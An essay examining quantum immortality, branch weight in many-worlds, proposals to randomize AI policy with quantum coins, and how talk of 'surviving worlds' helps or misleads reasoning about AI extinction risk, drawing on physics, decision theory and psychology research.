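Quantum immortality is the idea that conscious beings should always expect to find themselves alive, because they have experiences only in the branches where they survive. A biography quoted in *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses Everett's "Many-Worlds" Multiverse* (2023) reports that Everett firmly believed his theory made him immortal. Most modern discussions reject the idea, including those by people who accept many-worlds.

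The physicist Max Tegmark made the argument widely known with a thought experiment in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1998). A device measures a particle that has equal amplitudes for "up" and "down". "Up" produces a click, and "down" instantly kills the experimenter. If there is only one history, the experimenter has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten rounds. In many-worlds, someone who remembers hearing ten clicks is certain to exist. Tegmark says this person could reject collapse theories with about 99.9 percent confidence but could never convince anyone else.

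Quantum immortality extends the argument to every danger. Any accident or illness leaves the victim alive in some branch, so believers expect to be that survivor, however little weight the branch has.

### Where the weight goes

Mallah's main objection is that weight is lost at every death and nothing replaces it. After ten rounds, the experimenter's living versions have 1/1,024 of the weight they started with. The loss is easy to overlook because weight and probability usually go together. The total weight of a person's branches stays the same if a measurement kills nobody, and each result's probability is its share of that total. But if the measurement kills half of the person's versions by weight, the survivors make up all of a total that is half as large.

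To show why the total matters, Mallah imagines a classical universe so large that it contains many exact copies of every person, each on a different planet. If half of a person's copies die, the rest gain nothing, since no consciousness moves to them from the dead. Mallah then supposes that the victims take several minutes to die. During those minutes, the experiment is obviously a disaster for them. The survivors end up in the same condition as if the deaths had been instant, so a quicker death wouldn't make the experiment safe.

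This seems a decisive objection to treating survival as certain when making choices. Turchin replies in *Forever and Again* that merging timelines could make up for the lost weight. Merging would then have to restore weight as fast as death removes it, but decoherence keeps branches apart. Mallah wrote the paper partly out of fear that the argument would lead people to risk their lives, though it gives them no good reason to do so.

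Tegmark doubts immortality for a different reason, which is that most deaths are gradual. As people age, their brain cells fail and their awareness fades little by little, so no sharp line separates branches with experience from branches without it. He thinks the argument for immortality works only if a quantum event decides who dies and death comes before the victim can notice. An AI catastrophe would probably give many people time to notice. Mallah agrees that we are not immortal but thinks gradual death is irrelevant, because the branches in which a person remains fully conscious lose weight whether death in the other branches is gradual or sudden.

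Mallah also argues that if people lived forever without losing branch weight, nearly all their experience would come at immense ages, so finding yourself at 40 would be astonishing. Tegmark accepts that he should then expect to be the oldest person on the planet. This argument from age is less persuasive than the objection about weight, because it treats the present moment as a random draw from a whole life, and even an immortal has to be 40 at some point. It also doesn't rule out a few extremely old survivors in branches of tiny weight.

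### The costs of rejecting it

The most detailed recent defense of quantum immortality is O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025). It addresses supporters of many-worlds who want to add as little as possible to the quantum state, and it covers only instantaneous deaths. O'Brien concedes that they can reject quantum immortality but thinks they must then give up other views they hold.

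The philosopher David Papineau denies that surviving many rounds of Tegmark's experiment would give you evidence for many-worlds. He argues that many-worlds guarantees that someone survives but makes it no more likely that you are that person. O'Brien compares this with Roger White's argument that other universes can't explain why the constants of physics in ours allow life, since their existence makes it no more likely that ours would. Anyone who accepts Papineau's argument should apparently accept White's too, yet several prominent many-worlds theorists find the multiverse explanation reasonable. O'Brien also thinks Papineau's argument needs a hidden fact about identity, beyond body and memory, that would allow you to have been one of the versions who died. Without such a fact, "I am the survivor" is trivial, because after the experiment "I" can't refer to anyone else.

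Mallah's way of counting avoids both problems. Suppose that 200 people out of 10 billion go through one round. About 100 survive if there is a single history, and half survive by weight if many-worlds is true. Either way, survivors make up about one in 100 million of all observers, so being a survivor favors neither theory. The count involves no hidden identity. The constants of physics are a different case because a single universe with the wrong constants would have no observers. Mallah has to treat you as a random pick from all observers, which is controversial, but O'Brien's criticism of Papineau doesn't rule it out.

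For someone who has yet to face the danger, O'Brien separates the question of what will happen from the question of what the person will experience. The Born rule answers the first. The second can mean asking what the person's successors will experience, given that there will be some, and on that reading the branches without successors are irrelevant. O'Brien compares it to asking what sort of home you could give a child if you had one. Wallace admits that he has no conclusive argument against valuing only the branches where you are alive. O'Brien adds that Wallace's theorem can't supply one, because it starts from a list of possible rewards and leaves open whether oblivion belongs on it.

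He is right that physics doesn't determine what people should value. But the answer to a question that assumes you survive can't settle whether to take the risk, just as knowing what home a child would have doesn't settle whether to have the child. Even in a world with one history, people who ask what they will experience if they survive get the answer "survival". In many-worlds, a survivor is sure to exist, but that doesn't change how much branch weight is lost.

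O'Brien also imagines fusion reactors that, according to the best physics, should destroy everyone within five minutes but have run for more than twenty years. People would eventually stop being afraid, and he takes this as a sign that quantum immortality is the easier view to live with. Perhaps it is, but only survivors would be there to get used to the reactors. His defense also sets aside concern for other people, and nearly all the lives at stake with AI are other people's, so it offers little comfort about AI.

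### Seven coins and a digit of pi

Turchin and Miller (2025) ask what people who believe in both quantum immortality and AI doom should expect to cause their survival. They use a thought experiment that James Miller suggested, which also appears in their online essay *Quantum Immortality*. Before going to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of pi, which you don't know. During the night, someone tosses seven quantum coins. You wake up if your guess is right or if all seven coins land heads, and otherwise you die in your sleep.

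Your guess has a 1/10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1/128 chance of all landing heads. If you wake up, the usual calculation gives the probability that you guessed right as

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) = 0.934

A believer in quantum immortality can't easily accept this number. They are already certain of waking up, and an event that was certain in advance can't change anyone's credence. They would therefore have to be 93.4 percent sure of the guess before going to bed, even though going to bed gives them no evidence about a digit of pi.

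The believer can instead treat the digit and the coins differently. The digit is a settled fact, so selection among branches cannot change it, but the coins land differently in different branches, so selection can favor the branches with seven heads. The believer therefore keeps a 10 percent credence that the guess is right, and still expects to wake up if it is wrong, in a branch with seven heads.

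The two answers depend on what waking up is evidence of:

| What you learn by waking up | How strongly it favors a right guess over a wrong one | Credence that you guessed right |
|---|---|---|
| You are part of the weight that survived | 128 to 1 | 93.4% |
| At least one version of you survived | 1 to 1 | 10% |

For AI, Miller and Turchin replace the digit with the possibility that the pessimists are wrong about the risk, and the coins with extraordinary luck. Suppose a pessimist gives a 10 percent chance to being wrong and, if right, a 1/128 chance that luck saves humanity. If humanity survives, this person should ordinarily be 93.4 percent confident that the danger was never as great as it seemed. A pessimist who believes in quantum immortality should instead remain 90 percent sure of having been right, and attribute survival to luck. Miller and Turchin see consequences for investments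 and reputations, since later generations might think the pessimists wise if luck had saved everyone and foolish if there had been little danger.

The paradox depends on the premise that survival is certain from the observer's point of view. Without that premise, you go to bed with a 10.7 percent chance of waking up and a 10 percent credence in your guess. If you wake up, you have learned something you were not sure of, so your credence rises to 93.4 percent. A commenter on the essay suggested a test in which other people check the digit each time a participant wakes up. Over many repetitions, they would find that the guess was right about 93.4 percent of the time.

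Another commenter compared belief in quantum immortality to hearing from a genie that you will become immortal. A reliable genie's promise would be evidence that your guess about the digit of pi was right, because the genie would know whether you were about to die. Believers in quantum immortality expect to survive whatever the digit is, so their expectation provides no evidence about pi. A third commenter doubted that death is special. People who have never been given a fedora could believe that they can experience only the branches without one. Unlike a dead person, someone with a fedora still has experiences, but this difference is no reason to think that the survivor's branch gains weight.

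### Would help show up in advance?

Miller and Turchin also consider a stranger possibility, which they call a "future anthropic shadow". If you are certain to survive, perhaps you should already expect to see events that will help you survive. Their example is a war over Taiwan, which would disrupt the chip supply and slow AI development. They acknowledge that they have not shown how branch weight could move back in time.

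Without such a mechanism, the idea confuses two dates. Suppose that branches with a war this year have 5 percent of the weight, and that humanity survives in half of those but in only 1 percent of the others. These numbers are invented. Among the survivors,

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.72

so 72 percent of them by weight will remember a war. But people today should still give the war a probability of 5 percent, because deaths many years from now don't change the weight of this year's branches.

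Even if quantum immortality were true, it would guarantee an observer's survival, not humanity's. A follow-up post, *Quantum immortality and AI risk*, describes an AI that kills everyone except the observer, whom it leaves in the ruins or keeps as a hostage. Someone who counted on being alive in 2100 would therefore have no reason to expect civilization or their family to survive too.

### Can a tiny branch explain anything?

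Anyone who sees a quantum coin land heads 100 times in a row should suspect that it is not fair, even if many-worlds guarantees a branch where a fair coin does this. That branch has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If the existence of a branch were enough to explain a result, no result could count against many-worlds.

Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, argues that life may be evidence for many-worlds. If life is extremely rare, a single history would probably contain none, whereas in many-worlds life exists somewhere even if its branches have very little weight. He considers the objection that this makes any anomaly too easy to explain. He replies that weight determines what a typical observer should expect to see, which is a different question from why there is any life at all, but he accepts that weight still limits the argument.

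That reply may help with the origin of life, but not with surviving AI. People who lived through the arrival of superhuman AI would want to know why their own history went well. Many-worlds implies that survivors exist whether alignment was easy or nearly impossible, so these people would have to compare how much branch weight survives under each explanation and look for evidence of what had stopped the AI.

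## Is it better to spread a risk across branches than to share it?

People who believe in many-worlds can arrange to do different things in different branches. An app called Universe Splitter lets you type in two options, then sends a signal to a laboratory in Switzerland, where a photon meets a partially silvered mirror, and your phone displays one of the options. If you always follow it, you will take each option in branches with half the total weight. Lit Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act*, an extract from a book by the physicist Sean Carroll, describes using the app to choose between pepperoni and sausage pizza. Others have suggested making decisions about AI this way, so that if one policy proves fatal, people in other branches will have tried something else.

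### Splitting the timeline

Nuño Sempere (2022) made such a proposal in *Measure is unceasing*. It also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*. Letting a quantum coin choose the color of your house creates new branches, but the same AI or pandemic could kill everyone in all of them. Sempere wanted to randomize decisions big enough to change who survives. If two branches of equal weight each face a 50 percent risk of extinction and always have the same outcome, the chance that at least one survives is 50 percent. If their outcomes are independent, the chance is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75 percent. Sempere acknowledged that people in either branch still have only a 50 percent chance of surviving.

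In one of Sempere's examples, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, would roll quantum dice to decide whether to invest in OpenAI. In another, random.org, a website that supplies random numbers, would generate them from quantum effects, so that many people's smaller choices would vary between branches. ESPR, a European summer program, had reportedly already used quantum random numbers to admit some of its students.

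Sempere later added a note that began "No longer as excited" and quoted two comments. The first was that there are so many branches that some would almost certainly survive anyway. The second was that quantum noise in genetic recombination will produce very different societies within a few hundred years at most, without any deliberate effort.

### Tossing a coin over AI policy

The commenter who said that some branches would survive anyway also gave an example. Suppose you think two theories are equally likely. Under the first, speeding up AI research in the United States brings a 98 percent chance of catastrophe, and not speeding it up brings none. Under the second, the reverse is true. If you toss a coin to decide, you have an even chance of choosing the wrong policy, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.98, or 49 percent, whether the coin is ordinary or quantum.

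An ordinary coin here is one that lands the same way in every branch. An unknown digit of pi, read as odd or even, would also work. If it decides the policy, every branch follows the same one, right or wrong. With a quantum coin, half the branches by weight follow each policy, so half are safe whichever theory is true. The commenter compared this to betting $50 on red and $50 on black at roulette instead of $100 on red.

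The commenter calculated that with the quantum coin, the chance that at least 40 percent of worlds survive rises from 50 to 100 percent, and the chance that at least 40 percent meet catastrophe rises from 48 to 99 percent. The catastrophe figures are slightly off, and the correct ones depend on what the 98 percent means. It could be a credence about a settled fact, in which case all the branches with the wrong policy meet the same fate, or it could be the fraction of those branches, by weight, that meet catastrophe.

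| Meaning of the 98% | Coin | Possible values of W | Chance that at least 40% survive | Chance that at least 40% meet catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence about a settled fact | Ordinary | 1 (51% likely) or 0 (49%) | 51% | 49% |
| Credence about a settled fact | Quantum | 1 (2% likely) or 0.5 (98%) | 100% | 98% |
| Share of branch weight | Ordinary | 1 (50% likely) or 0.02 (50%) | 50% | 50% |
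| Share of branch weight | Quantum | 0.51 for certain | 100% | 100% |

W averages 0.51 in every row. The quantum coin doesn't raise anyone's chance of survival, but it replaces a gamble on the whole future with a near-certainty that about half of the future, by branch weight, will go well.

### Straight lines and curves

Whether that is an improvement depends on how the value of the future rises with W. Suppose first that the value is linear, meaning that each additional hundredth of surviving weight is worth the same. Then

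E[a + bW] = a + b E[W]

and only the average matters, so the two coins are equally good. Wallace's theorem implies this if survival has a fixed utility and extinction another, though Price would deny that people have to value branches one at a time.

If the value is concave, the first hundredth of surviving weight is worth more than the last, and a guaranteed W is better than a gamble with the same average. The post *Taking different actions in different manyworlds timelines* takes this view and suggests that a second utopia might add less value than the first. A defender of Sempere's proposal compared it to a trolley problem in which the hostages are your own family. You would mainly want to save as many as possible, but you might also care a little that at least one survives.

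For an example of a concave value, imagine picking two branches at random by weight and hoping to find survivors in at least one. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − W)² = 2W − W²

In the first two rows of the table, the average is 0.51 with the ordinary coin and 0.755 with the quantum coin, so the quantum coin is the better choice.

But if it is good in itself for survival to happen somewhere, it may be equally bad in itself for catastrophe to happen somewhere, as the commenter with the two theories pointed out. *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023) treats weight as objective probability, yet suggests that the real existence of very unlikely futures may still raise moral problems. Someone who most wants to avoid having a catastrophe anywhere should hope to find survivors in both of the randomly picked branches. The chance of that is W², which averages 0.51 with the ordinary coin and only 0.265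 with the quantum one. This person should want all the branches to share the risk. If you give equal importance to both hopes, their average is

½(2W − W²) + ½W² = W

and you are back to a straight line. To prefer the quantum coin, you therefore need a reason to care more about having survivors somewhere than about having catastrophe nowhere.

A strong preference for survivors somewhere can also lead you to accept a much lower chance of survival for everyone. If you valued W at 2W − W², you would be as happy with a W of 0.30 for certain as with the ordinary coin, because 2(0.30) − 0.30² = 0.51. You would cut everyone's chance of survival from 51 to 30 percent to be sure that somebody lives in a branch that the people here will never see. It seems reasonable to use the preference to break ties, but not to justify so large a cut.

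### Carroll's machine

If every branch counted in full, utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should build a machine that does nothing but make quantum measurements. Carroll points out that each measurement would double the world's well-being, though nobody would notice any difference. *Ethics in Many Worlds* describes a similar puzzle in which every world becomes ten each day. Two hours at a spa in ten days would then be better than five hours today, because 10¹⁰ copies of you would enjoy them.

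Carroll responds by multiplying the well-being in each branch by the branch's weight. Physicists have to weight energy the same way, because otherwise it isn't conserved. On this view the machine achieves nothing, since it only divides the same total weight among more branches. *Ethics in Many Worlds* reports that a philosopher of physics gave much the same reply to the spa example. Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, also doubts that value grows exponentially as branches multiply.

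Carroll's machine is a good argument against counting branches, but it doesn't show that value is linear in the weight W. The machine leaves W unchanged, so it also leaves 2W − W² unchanged. A believer can agree that weight matters and still think that the first half of the weight matters more than the second. Carroll's rule excludes this view because it adds up the weighted amounts, but the machine example gives no separate reason to add them.

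Carroll later nearly changed his mind about this. *Inequality Penalty* quotes a conversation in which the philosopher Lara Buchak asked him to imagine a hundred possible future Carrolls. He could give each of them $1 million, or give 98 of them $1 million, one nothing and one $20 million. The unequal plan pays $18 million more in total. Buchak thinks a rational person may still reject it out of concern for the worst-off, even knowing that only one of the hundred will be real. Carroll realized that if a quantum device made the choice, all of them would be real, and said that this might be "a life-changing moment". When a listener raised the subject again, he answered that many-worlds was a distraction and that the right choice would be the same with ordinary probabilities. He added that none of his future selves could complain, because he had made the decision himself. That defense doesn't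 extend to a government that uses a quantum coin to make a decision about AI, because most of the people in the losing branches would have had no say.

A person who is cautious about the total will choose the quantum coin to avoid any risk that W is 0, but a person who cares about equality between branches should choose the ordinary coin, since everyone then shares the same fate, even if it is extinction. Carroll doesn't think inequality between people in different worlds should matter much. Many of the usual reasons for disliking inequality, such as the power it gives some people over others, don't apply when the groups can never meet.

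Adrian Kent's *One world versus many* (2009) lists several other ways of ranking a set of futures. A "future self elitist" mainly wants the best possible future to happen somewhere, and so would clearly choose the quantum coin. A "Price-Rawlsian" looks first at the worst-off future self and should prefer the ordinary coin, because it gives an even chance that nobody dies. Kent also describes a "distribution engineer", who scores pairs of branches as well as single ones. If survival counts as 1 and extinction as 0, a simple version of this score is aW + bW², which is concave when b is negative and convex when b is positive. Kent says it is dogma to call such people irrational. That seems right, but a coherent preference can still be a poor guide to policy.

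### If survivors could help

Concern for survivors somewhere would be easier to justify if they could rescue people elsewhere. *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* imagines ten identical universes, in each of which you are tied to a trolley track. Button A has a 10 percent chance of stopping the trolley in all ten. Button B is certain to stop it in exactly one. Each saves one life on average. But suppose that you are a surgeon who can revive your dead copies, and that there is a probability p that travel between universes is possible. Button B then saves

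(1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p

lives on average. Travel of this kind would require new physics, because nothing in the Schrödinger equation allows a person to cross into another branch.

Matolcsi's payment scheme would have a similar effect without any travel. If survivors with a weight of 0.5 could pay the AIs in doomed branches to spare people, a quantum coin could protect almost everyone. If an ordinary coin came up wrong, there would probably be no survivors to pay. Value would be concave in W because of what survivors could do, not because anyone prefers variety. This is a better reason to spread the risk than the Mona Lisa argument, on which a perfect copy is worth less than the original, but it depends on the scheme working.

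### Choosing wrongly on purpose

Choosing a policy by quantum coin guarantees that people in half the branches will follow the worse one. Some philosophers think many-worlds undermines morality in a similar way. Pruss (2021) argues that if a person continues into every branch, some branches will contain good actions and others bad ones, whatever the person decides. *Many worlds and moral responsibility* (2024) argues that responsibility requires a continuing self and free action, and that many-worlds puts both in doubt. Miller (2006), in *Morality in a branching universe*, reports a related argument from Robert Adams and Mark Heller about the theory that all possible worlds are concrete places. They argue that, on this theory, if you refrain from a crime, a counterpart somewhere commits it, so nothing you do can change the total amount of good.

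Branches differ from such worlds because choices can affect their weights. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Wallace says he hopes there is no branch in which he decided to shoot someone that morning. A bizarre series of nerve signals might make his finger move, but he would not call that a decision. If he is right, people of good character act well in nearly all of their branches. Someone who tosses a quantum coin to choose a policy has made the same decision to toss it in every branch, and critics can judge that decision by what the person knew.

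Wallace thinks many-worlds should make little difference to people's choices. He allows that someone who once drove home drunk without an accident might be more horrified to learn that somebody died in another branch, and might become more careful. But he says anyone who had thought clearly about small chances of terrible outcomes should have been worried already.

### What the coin costs

Random choice is harmless only when the options look equally good. Suppose you have a credence of 0.6 that one policy is safe and 0.4 that the other is, and that the wrong one is always fatal. Following your favorite everywhere gives a 60 percent chance of survival, while a fair quantum coin gives 50 percent. Someone who values W at 2W − W² does best by matching the weights to the credences, with 60 percent of the branches following the favorite. The chance of survival is then

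(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52

so even this person's ideal coin costs 8 percentage points. For anyone whose values are linear, that is a pure loss.

The coin also adds little if the branches would have differed anyway. If the two policies look equally good, the average of 2W − W² is 0.50 when every branch follows the same policy. If people would follow one policy in 70 percent of the branches and the other in 30 percent without a coin, the average is already 0.71, and a fair quantum coin would raise it only to 0.75. Sempere doubted that small random events change extinction risk much, and a defender of the proposal argued that the existing branches are very closely correlated. The defender imagined that for quantum luck alone to prevent dangerous AI, the first few researchers to discover how to build it might have to die mysteriously of aneurysms until the world took notice.

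Both sides could be right about different decisions. The weather or an illness may already tip a close decision different ways in different branches. When nearly everyone favors one option, the branches will agree, but usually for a reason, and overriding that agreement at random would do harm. The proposal is therefore most useful when the evidence is evenly balanced but the people in charge would all choose the same way, perhaps out of habit or self-interest, though they are also the people least likely to let a coin decide.

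Another forum participant argued that randomness is useful when prospects are grim. If saving the world takes 500 units of progress, a 1 percent chance of 501 units is better than a guarantee of 409. This is a good reason to gamble, but an ordinary gamble would work just as well, because the benefit comes from raising the average of W, not from spreading it. The same applies to giving a whole donation to one of two alignment groups, chosen at random, if half the money would be too little for either.

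People would also have to stick to the plan after the toss, and a reply to *Taking different actions in different manyworlds timelines* warned that those who dislike the result may not. In the 60–40 example, people in the branches with the less promising policy would believe that switching would raise their own chance of survival from 40 to 60 percent. If they all switched, every branch would have the same policy and the risk would no longer be spread.

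## When does talk of worlds help, and when does it mislead?

Most people who talk about surviving worlds use the idiom to think about an uncertain future, and hardly any of them plan to toss a quantum coin. Yudkowsky suggested much the same use in 2008, writing that picturing worlds may help because people handle probabilities badly. Psychologists have tested a similar idea by asking whether people reason better about counts than about percentages.

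### Counting cases

Suppose that 1 percent of the 40-year-old women who go for routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram comes out positive for 80 percent of the women with cancer and for 9.6 percent of the women without it. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer? In an early study, 95 out of 100 physicians put the answer between 70 and 80 percent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

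(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078

The problem is easier in whole numbers. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer, or about 8 percent. Counts like these, which all come from one group, are called natural frequencies.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students who did not know Bayes' theorem. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a sound method. The students solved 16 percent of the problems when the numbers were given as probabilities and 46 percent when they were given as natural frequencies. In a shorter version that required less arithmetic, the figures were 28 and 50 percent.

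Talk of worlds can help by turning probabilities into cases to count. Suppose a company's alignment method works in 20 of 100 worlds. A safety test approves the method in 18 of those 20 and mistakenly approves it in 40 of the other 80. If the test approves the method, 58 worlds remain, and the method works in 18 of them. Credence in the method should therefore rise from 20 to about 31 percent.

"We survive in 10 percent of worlds" has none of this structure. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted that percentages of a group would be as hard to use as probabilities, because they require the same arithmetic. Changing "10 percent" to "10 in 100" would not help much if the sentence contains no other number to combine it with.

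Most people fail to solve Bayesian reasoning problems even when given real natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, combined 90 results from 30 papers and found a clear benefit on average. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, give the success rates from that meta-analysis as 4 percent with probabilities and 24 percent with natural frequencies. In their own experiment, many of the people who failed had turned the counts back into probabilities. The three studies in *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* found lower success rates with natural frequencies, between 14 and 17 percent.

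The benefit also depends on the reader and the wording. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reported seven experiments with 4,909 people and found that natural frequencies beat probabilities only when the text was clearer. The usual version of one problem mentions "12 of every 15 such women", while the clearer version spells out which 15 women it means. Similarly, people who talk about worlds rarely spell out which worlds they mean.

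### A future that happens once

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think natural frequencies help because human minds evolved to learn from repeated experience. Doctors see thousands of mammograms, but superhuman AI will arrive only once, and nobody has experienced it yet. If repeated experience were the whole explanation, the benefit might not extend to such an event. The rival explanation is that counts make it easy to see which group is part of which, and this could help with a single event too.

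In *Another chance for good reasoning*, Pighin, Tentori and Girotto (2017) tested this with "numbers of chances", as in "she has 10 chances out of 1,000 of being ill". People understood these as different from frequencies, yet still reasoned better with them than with ordinary probabilities. This is good evidence that the benefit does not require repetition. It also suggests that the 100 worlds in the safety test example need not exist, since they serve the same purpose as 100 chances.

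The arrival of a particular bus is also a single event. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) showed people forecasts of when a bus would arrive. People made better decisions with a graph of dots, each standing for an equally likely arrival time, than with a written probability. But they did almost as well with a smooth curve, which has nothing to count, so a good picture may matter more than counting.

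None of this shows that talking about worlds improves forecasts about AI. Most of the experiments asked people to revise a probability after new evidence, using numbers the researchers supplied. A forecaster has to come up with the numbers, and imagining a hundred worlds doesn't help with that. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) also reports that training improves people's reasoning with probabilities as well as with frequencies. Someone with that training may have little need to talk about worlds.

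### Planning for three kinds of world

Talk of worlds is more useful for choosing what to work on. Some people say they are working for "worlds where alignment is moderately hard". If alignment is easy, humanity will probably be fine without their work, and if it is nearly impossible, their research will probably fail. They therefore choose projects that would matter if the difficulty is somewhere in between.

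The table uses invented numbers to compare two projects. The last two columns show how many percentage points each project would add to the chance of survival if that row's description of alignment were true.

| Alignment is... | Credence | Chance of survival without either project | Added by alignment research | Added by a treaty to slow AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 95% | 1 | 0 |
| Moderately hard | 30% | 20% | 10 | 5 |
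| Nearly impossible | 50% | 1% | 0.1 | 6 |

Without either project, the overall chance of survival is 25.5 percent. The research would add

(0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 3.25 percentage points

and 3 of those points come from the middle row. A researcher could ignore the other rows and hardly change the estimate. That makes planning easier, because the researcher can concentrate on one fairly detailed picture of the future.

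The shortcut works for this project only. The treaty would add

(0.2 × 0) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.5 × 6) = 4.5 percentage points

and two thirds of that comes from the bottom row, where a treaty could save people whom research could not. Someone who had decided in advance to care only about moderately hard worlds would value the treaty at 1.5 points and choose the research, which is the worse project. "Effort changes little in the other worlds" is a claim about a particular kind of effort, and people need to check it again for each project.

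The credences also have to stay in the calculation. If new evidence cut the credence in the middle row from 30 to 3 percent, the research would add only 0.3 points there, even though it would still help just as much if alignment turned out to be moderately hard.

The rows are possible worlds rather than branches, since the difficulty of alignment is probably a settled fact.

### Convenient worlds

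People who plan for one kind of world can come to believe they live in it. Yudkowsky warned about this in *Death with Dignity*, posted on April 1, 2022, under a title that presented it as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The date and title were partly a joke, but he did think humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, and he urged people to try to improve the odds without expecting to win.

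He measured this "dignity" in the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds earns one point. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 percent earns about as much as going from 33 to 50 percent, although the second improvement would save about 170 times as many lives on average. Whatever raises the odds most also raises the probability most, so the unit doesn't change which project is best. The unit is meant to keep people working. As *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains, people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing instead of whatever has the best chance.

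In the post, an imaginary questioner has a clever scheme that will probably fail, but proposes to act as if it will work because otherwise everyone is dead. Yudkowsky answers that this means leaving reality for an imagined world that is easier to save. He says people who do this once tend to do it again whenever they meet another unwelcome fact, and they don't keep track of how improbable their imagined world has become.

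Suppose a plan requires all of the following, with invented credences: a current training method keeps working in much more powerful systems (0.4), the major powers agree to a pause (0.2), every leading company obeys it (0.3), an early accident gives clear warning (0.5), and researchers get ten more years (0.3). If these are independent, the credence that all five hold is

0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0036

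or about 1 in 280. Even if the plan would then raise the chance of survival by 50 percentage points, it would add only 0.18 points overall, about an eighteenth of what the research in the table would add. Yudkowsky adds that desperate schemes often do harm. If this one lowered the chance of survival by a single point whenever an assumption failed, it would cost about five times as much as it gained.

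Assumptions are seldom independent, so multiplying their credences can make a plan look worse than it is. For example, a pause that every company obeyed would make ten more years much more likely. If that raised the last credence to 0.9, the product would be 0.0108, three times as large but still only about 1 percent.

Yudkowsky says that if expected utility ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could make exactly one such assumption. That is a good rule of thumb, but the number of assumptions matters less than the product of their probabilities. Two assumptions at 90 percent each leave 81 percent of the original credence, while one at 20 percent leaves only 20 percent.

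In what he calls the "surviving possible worlds", by contrast, people face how bad things are and prepare broadly, and then something turns out to be easier than they expected, in a way they could not have specified beforehand. He doubts that it will be the particular miracle anyone was counting on. He points out that an engineer who has misunderstood rocketry does not usually find that the rocket flies perfectly on half the fuel.

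*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and that people should maximize the log odds of survival, but calls Yudkowsky's slogan depressing. In card games, an "out" is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. A player who will lose without an ace should play as though the next card will be an ace. This makes sense when the player knows the deck and has nothing to lose, but neither condition clearly holds for AI. Nobody has a full list of the ways humanity could win, and someone who puts the chance of survival at 25 percent has a lot to lose by betting everything on one of them. People can plan for an out as long as they remember how unlikely it is.

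### Treating a share as a quota

The opposite mistake is to think "10 percent of worlds" means that a tenth of the worlds will be saved and the rest lost whatever anyone does.

People make a similar mistake about the weather. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey that asked 750 people in five cities what such a forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 3 out of 10 days with conditions like today's. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose this answer, but the most common answer in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens was that it will rain 30 percent of the time. Others thought it would rain in 30 percent of the region. These two misreadings imply that it will definitely rain somewhere or at some time. A woman in Athens came closer with "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow", so talk of alternative lives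 can also convey the right idea.

Misreading the rain forecast made little difference to people's plans. Those who took the percentage to mean a share of the region would take an umbrella when the forecast reached 50.6 percent, on average, compared with 55.9 percent for those who gave the meteorologists' answer. Similarly, someone who confuses credence with branch weight may still bet on survival in the same way, but the confusion can matter a great deal if it persuades them that effort is useless.

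Survival depends partly on what people do, unlike rain, which falls whether or not anyone carries an umbrella. In the table, the chance of survival is 25.5 percent if nobody carries out either project, and the research alone would raise it to 28.75 percent. A forecast that already assumes the research will happen would have to fall if the researchers quit, and the same is true of W.

The idea of a quota is also misleading because it suggests that branches compete to survive, like a hundred people competing for ten seats in a lifeboat. If people in one branch avert a disaster, the total surviving fraction goes up, and nobody in another branch has to die to keep it at 10 percent.

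### Rewriting five sentences

Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac gave them a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. Many thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters. The psychiatrist began saying instead that three to five out of every ten patients have such a problem, and patients seemed less anxious.

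Speakers can just as easily make clear what they mean by "worlds." The word has four possible readings, but two columns cover most uses. The numbers and dates in them are examples.

| Common sentence | If it reports a belief | If it describes branches |
|---|---|---|
| "We survive in 10 percent of worlds." | "I think humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving to 2100." | "Branches where humanity survives to 2100 have a tenth of the total weight, measured from today." |
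| "Most timelines are doomed." | "I think humanity will probably die out this century." | "Branches where humanity dies out this century have more than half the weight, measured from today." |
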